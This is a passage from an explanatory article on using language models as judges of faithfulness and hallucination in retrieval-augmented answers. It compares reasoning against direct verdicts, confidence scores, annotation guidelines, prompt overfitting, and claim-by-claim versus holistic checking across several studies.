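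Chegini and colleagues' most successful remedy was to run the judge with and without reasoning and average the two scores. Suppose a faithful answer gets a mistaken 0.99 with reasoning and 0.30 without, while an unfaithful answer gets 0.97 and 0.80. Reasoning alone ranks the two answers in the wrong order, but their averages are 0.645 and 0.885, so a threshold can separate them.

On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% to 79.2%, well above either mode alone. In the reported results, the average matched or beat the better mode across the faithfulness datasets, in both accuracy and recall at 1%. It did not always do so on the safety data, where Qwen2.5-32B's recall was 33.0% with averaging and 36.1% with direct verdicts alone. Averaging adds little computation if the reasoning mode is already in use, since the direct run produces only a verdict.

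Averaging in this way requires access to the token probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their models. The obvious substitute is to have the judge state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues report results for this only on safety classification, with QwQ-32B:

| Source of the score | Recall at 1%: no reasoning | Recall at 1%: reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
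| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Recall with stated confidence was zero on several of the datasets. Stated confidence and token probabilities ranked the texts in a similar order, but stated numbers are coarse. If 3% of the harmless texts all receive a stated confidence of 95, no threshold can flag only 1% of them, because it must flag the whole group or none of it. Reasoning improved results with stated confidence but worsened them with token probabilities.

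The other remedy tested only on safety data was an instruction to answer "unsafe" only when certainty reached a given threshold, which ranged from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, the 90% threshold raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% from 21.5% to 40.1% with reasoning on, but direct verdicts still did better overall. A faithfulness prompt could easily include the same instruction, but these results don't show whether it would help.

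### Thinking modes in 2026

Some detectors now let users turn reasoning on or off. IBM's Granite Guardian, which can check RAG answers among other things, either writes out its reasoning before giving a score or returns the score alone.

Two benchmarks from 2026 report gains from switching reasoning on, but neither gave the judge a retrieved passage to check against. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered facts in Wikipedia passages and question-answering data, then asked five Qwen3 models to find the errors from memory. On average, the models located and corrected more errors with thinking on. When the text described invented people or places, thinking made the models answer "uncertain" less often and flag more of the inventions. This fits the idea that reasoning makes a judge more willing to commit to a verdict, though in this test that willingness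 helped.

In *AgentHallu* (2026), the judge read a record of the steps an AI agent took to carry out a task and decided whether the record contained a hallucination. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's F1 from 51.8% to 58.6%. The task is closer to a faithfulness check because the record contains some of the evidence, but a long chain of actions is a different kind of source from a passage.

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, did give their models source documents. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, on 24,100 claims with reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini. They trained a second version on the same claims without the reasoning, then tested both on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims and source documents. Balanced accuracy was 78.1% with reasoning and 57.5% without. Without fine-tuning, the original model scored 55.7% when asked for a direct verdict and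 51.4% with a chain-of-thought prompt.

Reasoning probably accounts for less than the full 20-point gap. AlignScore, a checker about a third of the size that writes no reasoning, scored 70.4% on the same test, so a small model can do much better than 57.5% without reasoning. On a set of scientific claims, the version without reasoning scored only 21.7%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that something else was wrong with it, perhaps its output format. The untrained model's drop with chain-of-thought prompting is easier to believe, and it resembles the poor results from weak models in 2023.

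Rao and colleagues also sorted the fine-tuned model's verdicts by reasoning length and found that accuracy was highest at medium lengths. After very short reasoning the model tended to accept too many claims, often because they shared words with the document, and after very long reasoning it rejected too many. Harder claims probably call for longer reasoning, so length may not cause the errors.

There is much less evidence on reasoning for the newest models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact at low and high reasoning effort. Balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets, was 73.8% at low effort and 74.1% at high effort. But the prompt told the model not to write any reasoning, and it did little hidden reasoning at either setting. It usually did none at low effort, and the median at high effort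 was 21 tokens, about a sentence. The result therefore shows little about what longer reasoning would do, and Do Rosario and Atef note that they never tested a prompt that invited it.

Their counts show that GPT-6 Astra at low effort, when it gives a nearly direct verdict, caught 86% of the unsupported claims but also flagged about 27% of the supported ones. OpenAI's interface doesn't provide this model's token probabilities, so users can't reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a claim.

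Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. They gave it the source and asked for a verdict with probabilities but no explanation. It missed 5.9% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the faithful ones. At those rates, the company with 10,000 answers would catch about 470 errors and get about 2,740 false alarms.

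Stated confidence would not help much to separate correct flags from false ones. Across five kinds of error, including unfaithfulness to a source, GPT-6 Sol stated a confidence of 0.9 or more for 69% of its mistakes. It wrote no explanation before any of them, so a judge can be confidently wrong without reasoning aloud first.

Both studies also tested decision models, which return a label with a probability and write no text. One of these, Perplexity Decider, had the same balanced accuracy on RAGTruth as GPT-6 Sol, about 82.7%. Its pattern of errors was the opposite, as it wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the faithful answers but missed 31.5% of the unfaithful ones. In the company's 10,000 answers, it would catch about 340 errors and raise about 300 false alarms.

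## Adding annotation guidelines to the prompt

A threshold on a judge's score controls how readily the judge flags answers, but not which kinds of detail it treats as errors. The strict definition of faithfulness counts Florida as an error but not 20 July, and the simplest way to make a judge apply that definition is to put it in the prompt.

### What guidelines settle

A prompt that only asks whether the source supports the answer leaves the judge to decide how to treat common knowledge, inference, paraphrase, partial support and severity. The effect of a single rule is easiest to see in the Apollo answer without its false last sentence: "Apollo 11 lifted off from Florida on 16 July and landed on the Moon on 20 July."

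| Rule added to a bare prompt | "Florida" | "20 July" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Judge decides | Judge decides | Either |
| Outside knowledge gives no support, even if it is true | Flag | Judge decides | Unfaithful |
| Whatever follows from the passage has support | Judge decides | Pass | Either |
| Common knowledge counts as support | Pass | Pass | Faithful |
| Only what the passage states outright has support | Flag | Flag | Unfaithful |

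A prompt must include both the rule on outside knowledge and the rule on inference to express the strict definition. A judge given only the rule on outside knowledge could still flag 20 July because the passage never gives that date, and a judge given only the rule on inference could still pass Florida as common knowledge.

Published prompts show how researchers handle the other questions. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn database facts into sentences and a judge score each sentence for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Their prompt tells the judge to accept any wording with the same meaning, so "lifted off" would be acceptable for "launched". It also sets penalties by severity. One small unsupported claim in an otherwise faithful sentence lowers the score by one point, while reversing a relation, such as who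 is whose brother, lowers it to 2. Without a scale like this, two judges could both notice the mention of Florida and still give very different scores.

The prompt also needs to explain what counts as partial support. The TREC prompt defined it in one line, and GPT-4o often chose that label when a passage had only its theme in common with the sentence. A guideline could add that a shared theme does not count as support.

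Hedged statements are another problem. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about audio clips, gives its judge detailed rules for them. The judge accepts a guess about who made a recording, or where, if the answer labels it as a guess, but rejects a wrong technical term even with "likely" in front of it. A bare prompt doesn't include this distinction.

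### Taking the guidelines away

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) measured what guidelines contribute by removing them from a working prompt. The judge checked texts of about five sentences, written by language models, against structured data on weather forecasts, phone specifications and football results. It had to quote the words that were wrong, assign them to one of six categories and give a one-sentence reason. Florida would fall under "Not checkable" and the moonwalk under "Contradictory". Some categories, such as repetition and awkward phrasing, have nothing to do with faithfulness.

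The base prompt included the guidelines that the human annotators had used, with an example for each category and a list of hints. In the hints, the judge was instructed to mark a whole fact instead of a single word, to skip anything it was unsure of, and to ignore subjective descriptions such as "a lightweight smartphone". It was also instructed to accept rounded temperatures in weather reports, such as 11°C for 10.71°C.

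The researchers tested four variations on 84 texts they had annotated themselves. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on Llama 3.3. Each cell lists F1, gamma and the average number of errors marked per text, in that order.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base: guidelines and short reasons | 0.20 / 0.13 / 2.4 | 0.25 / 0.20 / 1.0 |
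| Guidelines removed | 0.11 / 0.08 / 3.4 | 0.20 / 0.16 / 1.6 |
| Reasons removed | 0.22 / 0.13 / 2.2 | 0.24 / 0.18 / 1.1 |
| Chain-of-thought added | 0.09 / 0.10 / 0.8 | 0.24 / 0.19 / 1.1 |
| Five labelled examples added | 0.25 / 0.18 / 2.5 | 0.21 / 0.16 / 1.4 |

F1 here gives partial credit when the judge and the annotator mark overlapping words, but only if they also choose the same category. Gamma measures how well the two sets of marks line up, allowing for near misses, and equals 1 for a perfect match. All the scores are low, but people found the task hard too. When the seven annotators marked the same 12 texts, their average agreement with one another was only 0.44 on F1 and 0.40 on gamma.

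Removing the guidelines lowered both judges' scores and made both mark more errors. People marked about 2.5 errors per text in the main test set. If the rate was similar in the 84 texts, removing the guidelines would have lowered Llama's precision from roughly 20% to 10% and DeepSeek's from roughly 44% to 26%, while DeepSeek's recall stayed near 17%. The guidelines apparently helped mostly by preventing false alarms, which makes sense because most of the hints concern things to leave unmarked.

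The drop may not be due only to removing the hints, because the researchers removed the category examples at the same time. They kept the list of categories, so even the prompt without guidelines was more detailed than a bare question.

### Why reasoning made Llama mark fewer errors

Chain-of-thought affected Llama 3.3 most, reducing its marks per text from 2.4 to 0.8. On the same rough assumption, its recall would have fallen from about 20% to 6%, while precision stayed just under 20%. Kasner and colleagues explain that the model tended to "overthink", listing a possible error in its reasoning, then giving an argument against marking it and leaving it out.

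The guidelines may have made this worse. They included an instruction to skip doubtful cases, and a model that writes out arguments on both sides will produce reasons for doubt. With Florida, it might write that the passage names no launch site, then that Apollo missions did leave from Florida, and finally that the case isn't clear enough to mark. The researchers added chain-of-thought only to the prompt with guidelines. A prompt with reasoning but no guidelines would show whether the instruction to skip doubtful cases was the cause.

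On FINAL, reasoning also made a larger Llama model list fewer errors, but the model's F1 rose. The plain prompt used on FINAL had no rule about skipping doubtful cases.

Chain-of-thought prompting barely changed DeepSeek-R1's results, as expected of a model that already reasons before it replies. Removing the short reasons made little difference to either judge. The judge wrote each reason before quoting the faulty words, so the reason could in principle have influenced what it quoted, but by then the judge had already started an entry in its list. GPT-4o, tested later with the base prompt, sometimes wrote in its reason that the text agreed with the data, then marked the text as an error anyway.

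The five labelled examples helped Llama but hurt DeepSeek. Kasner and colleagues therefore recommend detailed guidelines but not specific examples, and suggest that their long examples distracted the model. With only 84 texts and one annotator for each, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 aren't meaningful, and those of 0.04 or 0.05 are uncertain too. The strongest evidence for guidelines is that Llama's F1 nearly halved without them.

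### Rules that judges ignore or misread

A rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. The researchers reviewed 108 error annotations that six models made with the base prompt and found 52 fully correct. The models repeatedly flagged subjective phrases such as "long-lasting usage", although hints in the prompt explicitly ruled this out. They also flagged rounded numbers, but the hint about rounding mentioned only weather forecasts, so it may have been unclear whether it applied to phones. Crowdworkers, who had passed a qualification test on the same guidelines, did no better, with 49 of 108 annotations fully correct.

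Guidelines written for people can also contain instructions that make little sense to a model. One hint reads "Annotate only according to your own knowledge" and tells annotators to skip a fact if they feel tempted to look it up on Google or ask ChatGPT. This is a sensible way to keep crowdworkers from using outside help, but a language model might take it as permission to rely on its memory, which is how GPT-4o came to accept true but unsupported details on FINAL. Anyone who pastes human guidelines into a prompt should probably check them first for instructions that a model could misread.

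The test is also somewhat circular, because the people who wrote the guidelines labelled the 84 texts. A judge that reads the guidelines learns those annotators' conventions, as intended, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily show better error detection. For example, a judge that learns to accept 11°C for 10.71°C agrees more often with these annotators but would agree less often with a team that wanted exact figures.

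### A rubric for every question: MISHAP-Bench

General guidelines apply the same rules to every answer, whereas Soi and colleagues gave the judge a short rubric for each of their 12,000 questions. The benchmark concerns audio, so its numbers may not carry over to documents. However, the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, read a written description of each clip rather than hearing it, which makes its task fairly similar to checking an answer against a passage. Half of the questions were about the clip itself, and half were about related facts in the world, for which the judge could search the web.

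The language model MiniMax M3 wrote the rubrics from the template "Hallucinated if …. Grounded if …." The researchers then compared the judge's verdicts with human labels and revised the rubrics where the two disagreed. Their example is a question about the violin technique in a solo piano clip. A rubric that requires an explicit correction would wrongly fail the answer "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", so they would broaden it to accept an admission of uncertainty.

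For the Apollo question, a rubric might be "Unfaithful if the answer names a launch site. Faithful if it gives only the dates or says that the passage does not name a site." This rubric specifies in advance which answers are faithful, so the judge mostly has to check which description the answer fits. It is more like an answer key than a set of annotation guidelines, and someone has to write a new one for every question.

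The researchers added the parts of their judge one at a time and measured agreement with human labels after each addition. The complete judge reached a kappa of 0.797.

| Added to the judge | Change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Initial prompt | Starting point |
| Rubric for each question | Largest gain |
| Six human-labelled examples | Further gain |
| Web search | Little change |
| Refined prompt | Another clear gain, to 0.797 |

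Two people agreed at a kappa of about 0.88, and the judge's kappa was within 0.08 of that. The judge's raw agreement was 90.1%, compared with about 94% between people.

The table can't show how much each part contributes by itself, because each gain depends on what was already in the prompt. Suppose the rubric and the examples both show the judge that admitting uncertainty is acceptable. Either one alone might raise kappa from 0.50 to 0.70, and both together to 0.72. Whichever part the researchers add first then appears to raise kappa by 0.20, and the other by only 0.02. Here they added the rubric first, so its measured gain may include improvement that the examples would also have produced.

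The same problem affects web search. Search might have helped more after the prompt was refined, since the final prompt gives detailed instructions on when to search and what to search for. It was also available for only half of the questions, which reduces its effect on the total. To measure the effect of each addition separately, the researchers would need to remove them one at a time from the finished judge, as Kasner and colleagues did with their prompt, or test all 16 combinations of the four.

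A separate test of wording comes closer to isolating the effects of the rubric and the prompt. Soi and colleagues compared three versions of the rubrics, with kappas of 0.722, 0.781 and 0.797, and three versions of the judge prompt, with kappas of 0.741, 0.749 and 0.797. The highest kappa is the same in both sets, so each set apparently changed one part of the finished judge. They conclude that the judge is not overly sensitive to wording, but kappa was 0.075 lower with the worst rubric than with the best, a difference about as large as the remaining gap between the judge and people.

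Annotators saw the rubric on screen as they worked, so some of their agreement with the judge may also come from having read the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement on the same labels that had guided the revisions, so a kappa of 0.797 on those 1,000 responses could overstate how well the judge would do on new ones.

### When more instructions make a judge worse

Longer guidelines give a judge more instructions to follow and so more chances to make mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared four prompts of about 45, 58, 245 and 301 tokens. (The lead author is not the Thakur of the TREC comparison.) The two short prompts only asked for a verdict. The two long ones included guidelines, and the longest also had brief examples. Each judge replied with one word.

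This test measured correctness, not faithfulness to a source. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and the judges compared the answers with a list of accepted ones. The task was easy for people, who agreed with the majority verdict about 98.5% of the time, so ambiguous questions can't explain the judges' mistakes.

Only the strongest judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, gained from the guidelines, agreeing slightly more with people as the instructions got longer. Mistral 7B's agreement changed little. The other judges agreed less, including three sizes of Llama-2, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, and Gemma 2B. Thakur and colleagues suggest that these weaker models can't follow many instructions at once.

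Length may not be the only cause, because the long prompts were also inconsistent. In the 245-token version, the judge had to decide between "True" and "False" but then reply "correct" or "incorrect". The 301-token version also required one of those last two words, but then allowed "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" if the judge had trouble deciding. That option came straight from the guidelines for human annotators, who could pass difficult cases on for review. A strong model can probably infer what the researchers wanted, but a weak one may not. A fairer test of length would compare a long, consistent prompt with a short one that contains the same rules.

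The strong judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, may also have gained little because, according to Thakur and colleagues, their idea of a correct answer already matched the guidelines. For faithfulness, models and people have no shared default for judging a detail like Florida. One of the trivia rules would even give the wrong result. It accepts an answer with extra information, such as "December 20, in Paris" when the question asked only for the date, as long as the addition isn't wrong, so it would also accept Florida.

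These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current models follow long instructions much better, but the finding still matters for anyone who uses a small model as a judge to save money. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) saw the same weakness in pilot tests with small local models. The models followed the refined guidelines unreliably and didn't consistently improve, so the researchers left them out of the main experiments.

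### Writing new rules from disagreements

Guidelines rarely cover every case at the start. Human annotation teams usually label a small batch, discuss where they differed and revise the rules. Kim and colleagues automated this process for a different task, which was to mark diseases, chemicals and other entities in biomedical abstracts. They gave a model the existing human guidelines and repeated the following steps on 10 abstracts with known labels:

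1. The model annotates the abstracts with the current guidelines.
2. A program compares the result with the correct labels and picks out the most common type of disagreement.
3. The model compares those mistakes with cases it got right and explains the difference.
4. It turns the explanation into one general rule with an exception, and inserts the rule into the guidelines.

The loop stops when agreement is high enough or when a new rule brings no improvement, in which case the researchers discard that rule.

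In one run, the model repeatedly missed conditions in lists of symptoms, such as "anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash" after "patients with". The new rule was to mark each condition in such a list, except for general words like "symptoms" and terms that only describe a gene or protein. Without those exceptions, the model might have caught the missed conditions but also marked far too many other terms.

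A faithfulness judge could acquire rules in the same way. If it kept flagging dates like 20 July as unsupported, the loop might add a rule that a date is supported when it can be counted from dates in the passage, unless the calculation needs an outside fact. The exception is needed because the model that wrote the answer could also reach a true date by combining the passage with a fact from its training.

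Kim and colleagues measured the final performance on 100 other abstracts. They report that adding guidelines improved the annotations, that reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts and that refinement helped further, though much room for improvement remained. This evidence is indirect for faithfulness, because an entity annotator mostly has to learn conventions about what to mark, while a faithfulness judge also has to search a source for missing evidence, and guidelines don't replace that search.

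### Tuning on 540 items, testing on 108

The separate set of 100 abstracts protects against overfitting. A prompt is overfitted when its rules suit the examples used to write them but don't work as well on new ones. Suppose a judge wrongly passes three answers that name a launch site the passage doesn't mention. Adding the rule "A launch site needs support from the passage" fixes all three and raises agreement on those examples, but the judge may still pass an answer that adds an astronaut's birthplace. Tuning can also build in the annotators' mistakes if someone keeps adjusting the prompt until it reproduces a wrong label.

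The September 2026 study by Kochelka and colleagues tested for this directly. Their sources were sets of short facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some true, some altered and some invented. Nine models turned the facts into sentences in four languages. The researchers labelled 540 of the sentences for faithfulness. They added to their guidelines whenever they met an unclear case, then rechecked every score against the finished guidelines. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, they repeatedly revised the judge prompt to match these labels. After settling on the final wording, they labelled another 108 sentences.

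They then gave the finished prompt to five judges. The kappa in the table is quadratic-weighted, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Kappa, 108 new items | Exact agreement, tuning | Exact agreement, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
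| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

DeepSeek's kappa dropped by 0.205 on the new items, while the other judges' scores fell only slightly or rose. This pattern is consistent with overfitting. The researchers had corrected the prompt in response to DeepSeek's mistakes on the 540 items, which inflated its score there. They did not use the other models in the tuning, so both sets were effectively new to those models.

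With only 108 new items, chance can't be ruled out as an explanation for the fall of about 7 points in DeepSeek's exact agreement. The fall in kappa is harder to attribute to chance. Randomness in the model's replies doesn't explain it, since kappa differed by only 0.024 when the researchers ran DeepSeek twice on the tuning items with the same prompt. They don't report DeepSeek's kappa on the new items with the untuned prompt, which would show whether the tuning still helped.

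The prompt was long and specific. It covered sentences in the wrong language, copied database formatting, looping text and translated names, and ended with eight worked examples. It included an instruction to treat every fact in the source as true, even if it was nonsense in the real world. Four of the five judges could evidently handle these instructions, which is a good sign for using detailed guidelines with current models. But the study didn't compare the prompt with a bare one, so it can't show how much the guidelines helped.

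Adding one line revealing whether the source facts were true, altered or invented made DeepSeek a worse judge. Its average score rose by 0.148 points and its kappa on the tuning items fell from 0.592 to 0.499, while Kimi K3's kappa fell only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.709. The line was accurate and did not change the task, since the judge was already supposed to ignore real-world truth.

The choice of judge also affected the main finding, which concerned whether models write less faithful sentences when the source contradicts what they have learned. Sentences from altered facts scored 0.049 points lower than sentences from true ones when Kimi K3 was the judge, and 0.177 points lower when DeepSeek was. DeepSeek had been within one point of the human score on 80.9% of the tuning items, which might have seemed good enough if no labels had been held out.

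## Checking claim by claim or judging the whole answer

Guidelines tell a judge what counts as an error. A prompt can also tell it how to work through the texts. One of the chain-of-thought prompts on FINAL, for example, asked for claim decomposition (splitting the answer into statements and checking each one), but nobody tested that step there on its own. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared it with judging the answer as a whole and with splitting the reference text instead. (This is Xinran Zhang, not the lead author of *Averaging Bias*.)

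### Four prompts and a reference answer

The judge in this experiment receives a question, a reference answer and the candidate answer to assess, but no retrieved passage. A reference answer is meant to contain what a good answer should say, so leaving part of it out may be a fault, whereas a passage usually contains plenty that the question doesn't call for.

The judge replies "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". An answer that is correct but leaves out part of the reference should get "partially supported". Zhang wrote four prompts:

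- **Split the answer:** list the answer's claims and check each one against the reference.
- **Rubric:** judge the whole answer on correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, ignoring style, without splitting it.
- **Split the reference:** list the reference's claims and check whether the answer covers each one.
- **Split both:** make both lists.

Each prompt took one call. Within each comparison, Zhang kept the judge model, the inputs and their layout the same and made the instructions similarly detailed. Zhang didn't limit the length of replies, so their cost is one of the results. The judges were Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which all now have successors. Zhang tested a fourth judge, Sonnet 4.6, on only the first two prompts.

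The prompts differed most on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several readings. Each cell gives accuracy, the share of partial answers the judge labelled partial, and the average tokens per call (prompt plus reply).

| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.75% / 55.5% / 570 | 56.5% / 16% / 475 | 55% / 12.5% / 505 |
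| Rubric | 85% / 70% / 493 | 72% / 46.5% / 410 | 69.75% / 45.5% / 424 |
| Split the reference | 97.5% / 95% / 631 | 93.25% / 87% / 526 | 86.75% / 74.5% / 547 |
| Split both | 90% / 80% / 852 | 80.25% / 61% / 701 | 75.5% / 52% / 738 |

Half of the 400 answers were complete, so a judge that always replied "supported" would score 50%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini scored only slightly higher when they split each answer into claims.

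Splitting both texts cost the most and was less accurate than splitting the reference alone. Accuracy may have been lower because the prompt doesn't include a rule for combining the two lists. If every claim in the answer has support but half of the reference is missing from the answer, the judge has no instructions on which list matters more.

Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than the rubric on ASQA. On QAMPARI, whose answers are lists of names, it used 63% to 69% more and scored barely higher, because the rubric was already above 99%. Splitting the answer used more tokens than the rubric on both datasets and was less accurate.

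### What each list can show

The Apollo passage can serve as the reference for a short answer, "Apollo 11 launched on 16 July and landed on the Moon on 20 July." A judge that splits this answer into claims gets two, finds support for both in the passage and returns "supported". A judge that splits the passage also gets the crew's names, finds them missing from the answer and returns "partially supported". The answer is completely faithful, so the first judge is wrong only if the label also requires completeness.

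The original, longer answer shows the opposite weakness:

| Detail | List of the answer's claims | List of the passage's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-off from Florida | Listed, without support | Not listed |
| All three men walked on the Moon | Listed, in conflict with the passage | Only "Armstrong and Aldrin landed" |
| The crew's names | Not listed | Listed, missing from the answer |

A judge that works only from the passage's claims has no claim about Florida to check. Zhang's reference-splitting prompt includes no question about content beyond the reference. Its high scores on ASQA therefore don't show whether it can catch a true but unsupported detail, and no part of the main comparison was designed to test that.

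The answers in Zhang's data that most resemble unfaithful ones are the wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, because they conflict with the reference. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer did at least as well as the rubric with every judge. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Split the answer | Rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
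| Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.75 | 96.75 | 97.25 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.25 | 93.0 | 95.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | – |

With Gemini and with Sonnet, splitting the answer did better than the rubric on 12 questions and worse on none. If the two prompts were equally good, a result this one-sided would happen only about once in 2,000 tries. With Opus and GPT-4.1, the prompts differed on only four questions, which could easily be chance. Splitting the answer also used slightly fewer tokens here (8 to 28 fewer per call).

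One question was about which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer was that you drive on the right. Opus rated the candidate "unsupported" when it split either text into claims, but "partially supported" when it used the rubric. Zhang suggests that checking claim by claim helps a judge notice contradictions but doesn't give it a list of what is missing.

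*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, concludes more broadly from Zhang's work that splitting a text breaks up a judge's reasoning about completeness and so hides omissions. But the best prompt on ASQA also split a text, so the problem there was which text the judge split.

Even without an inventory, judges that split the answer recognised 86.5% to 95% of the partial answers on QAMPARI, presumably because they could see that the reference list was longer.

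### The verdict came before the lists

All of Zhang's prompts ask for a JSON object with the verdict as its first field and the claims later. About 77% of the answer-splitting replies and 69% of the reference-splitting replies contained only that object. In those replies, the model listed the claims after giving its verdict, so the list could not have affected the verdict unless the model had done hidden reasoning first.

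The prompts may therefore have worked mainly by telling the judge what to look for. A small control test also suggests this. Zhang kept the rubric, including its mention of completeness and its instruction not to split the answer, but asked for the output fields of the answer-splitting prompt. On 50 ASQA answers, this version was 80% accurate with Opus and 62% with GPT-4.1, compared with 88% and 72% for the ordinary rubric and 78% and 58% for the answer-splitting prompt. Changing the output fields removed most of the rubric's lead, though the drop was only four or five answers per judge.

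A shortage of space doesn't explain the gap. The rubric stayed ahead whether Zhang capped replies at 128, 256 or 512 tokens.

### Reworded prompts

The main comparison was uneven because the rubric mentioned completeness and the first answer-splitting prompt did not. Zhang therefore wrote two more versions of each and tried them on 50 ASQA answers. One of the new answer-splitting prompts told the judge to focus on "factual accuracy and completeness".

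Opus scored 78% with all three versions of the answer-splitting prompt, and 88%, 94% and 94% with the three rubrics. Sonnet was tested only on the new versions, and scored 76% and 72% with answer-splitting and 88% with both rubrics. The gap evidently doesn't depend on one particular phrase, and adding the word "completeness" doesn't close it.

However, the reworded prompts don't show what a clear rule would do. The one that mentions completeness then lists three steps, all about claims in the candidate answer, so a judge could reasonably take "completeness" to mean checking every claim. None of Zhang's prompts states that an omission makes an answer "partially supported", although the scoring depended on that rule. A fairer test would split the answer into claims and include the rule in the prompt.

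### Exact copies, half answers and the author's own labels

Every "supported" answer was a word-for-word copy of the reference. A program made the partial answers on ASQA by joining the first half of the dataset's question-and-answer pairs. This makes the labels consistent, but a program that only checked whether the two texts were identical would score 100% on all three datasets. Because the supported answers are copies, the main test includes no complete answers in different words, so it can't measure how often reference-splitting would wrongly label such answers partial.

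Zhang tested reference-splitting on 100 answers that Opus and Sonnet wrote to ASQA questions. The three judges called only 19%, 23% and 36% of the full answers "supported" with the reference split, compared with 30%, 64% and 74% with the rubric. But nobody had checked the full answers against the reference, and some were incomplete. The shortened versions were even less reliable, because the program that cut them looked for full stops followed by spaces, and in 25 cases it returned the whole answer with an extra full stop, labelled partial. The test can therefore show that reference-splitting is strict, but not how often it is wrong.

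A more serious problem is that the ASQA labels may not describe real faults. For example, one question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The candidate answer gave 28 July 1923, which is correct, but the reference answer added that work on the arch began in 1928. Opus replied "supported" when it split the answer into claims and "partially supported" when it used the rubric. Only the second verdict counted as right, though many people asking the question would be satisfied with the date.

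Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand, 20 from each dataset, and disagreed with nine of the original labels. All nine were "partial" labels on ASQA answers that Zhang considered supported. The sample contained only ten ASQA answers labelled partial. The table gives the number of correct verdicts out of 60 under each set of labels.

| Judge | Original: answer / rubric / reference | Zhang's: answer / rubric / reference |
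|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 53 / 55 / 59 | 54 / 52 / 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 / 50 / 56 | 54 / 53 / 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 48 / 50 / 55 | 55 / 53 / 52 |

The order reverses for all three judges. Answer-splitting beats the rubric by only one or two answers, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. Still, Zhang's standard is closer to faithfulness than the original labels are, and by that standard the prompt that looked worst on ASQA may be as good as any other.

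### Omissions from a real source

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry with long source texts rather than short references. In *AbsenceBench*, they gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked what had changed. Three models found lines added to poems with an F1 of about 99.5%. When lines were missing instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2%. Fu and colleagues suspect that attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one piece of text to another, fails here because a gap contains no text to attend to. Scores rose considerably when they put a marker where each missing line had been, which fits that explanation. A judge can't use this remedy, because whoever places the markers must already know what is missing.

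Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on a task much closer to a faithfulness check. Each judge read the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note based on it. The researchers had removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the same note without the flaw, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. For eight versions of a judge from the GPT family, with reasoning off, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

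The team works at Composo, a company whose own product includes such a judge. Its prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", and the researchers tried two other wordings:

| Wording | Notes with an omission that the judge flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| "Omissions are NOT errors" | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Line deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the exclusion didn't make the judge look for omissions. An explicit instruction helped, but the judge still missed about three quarters of them.

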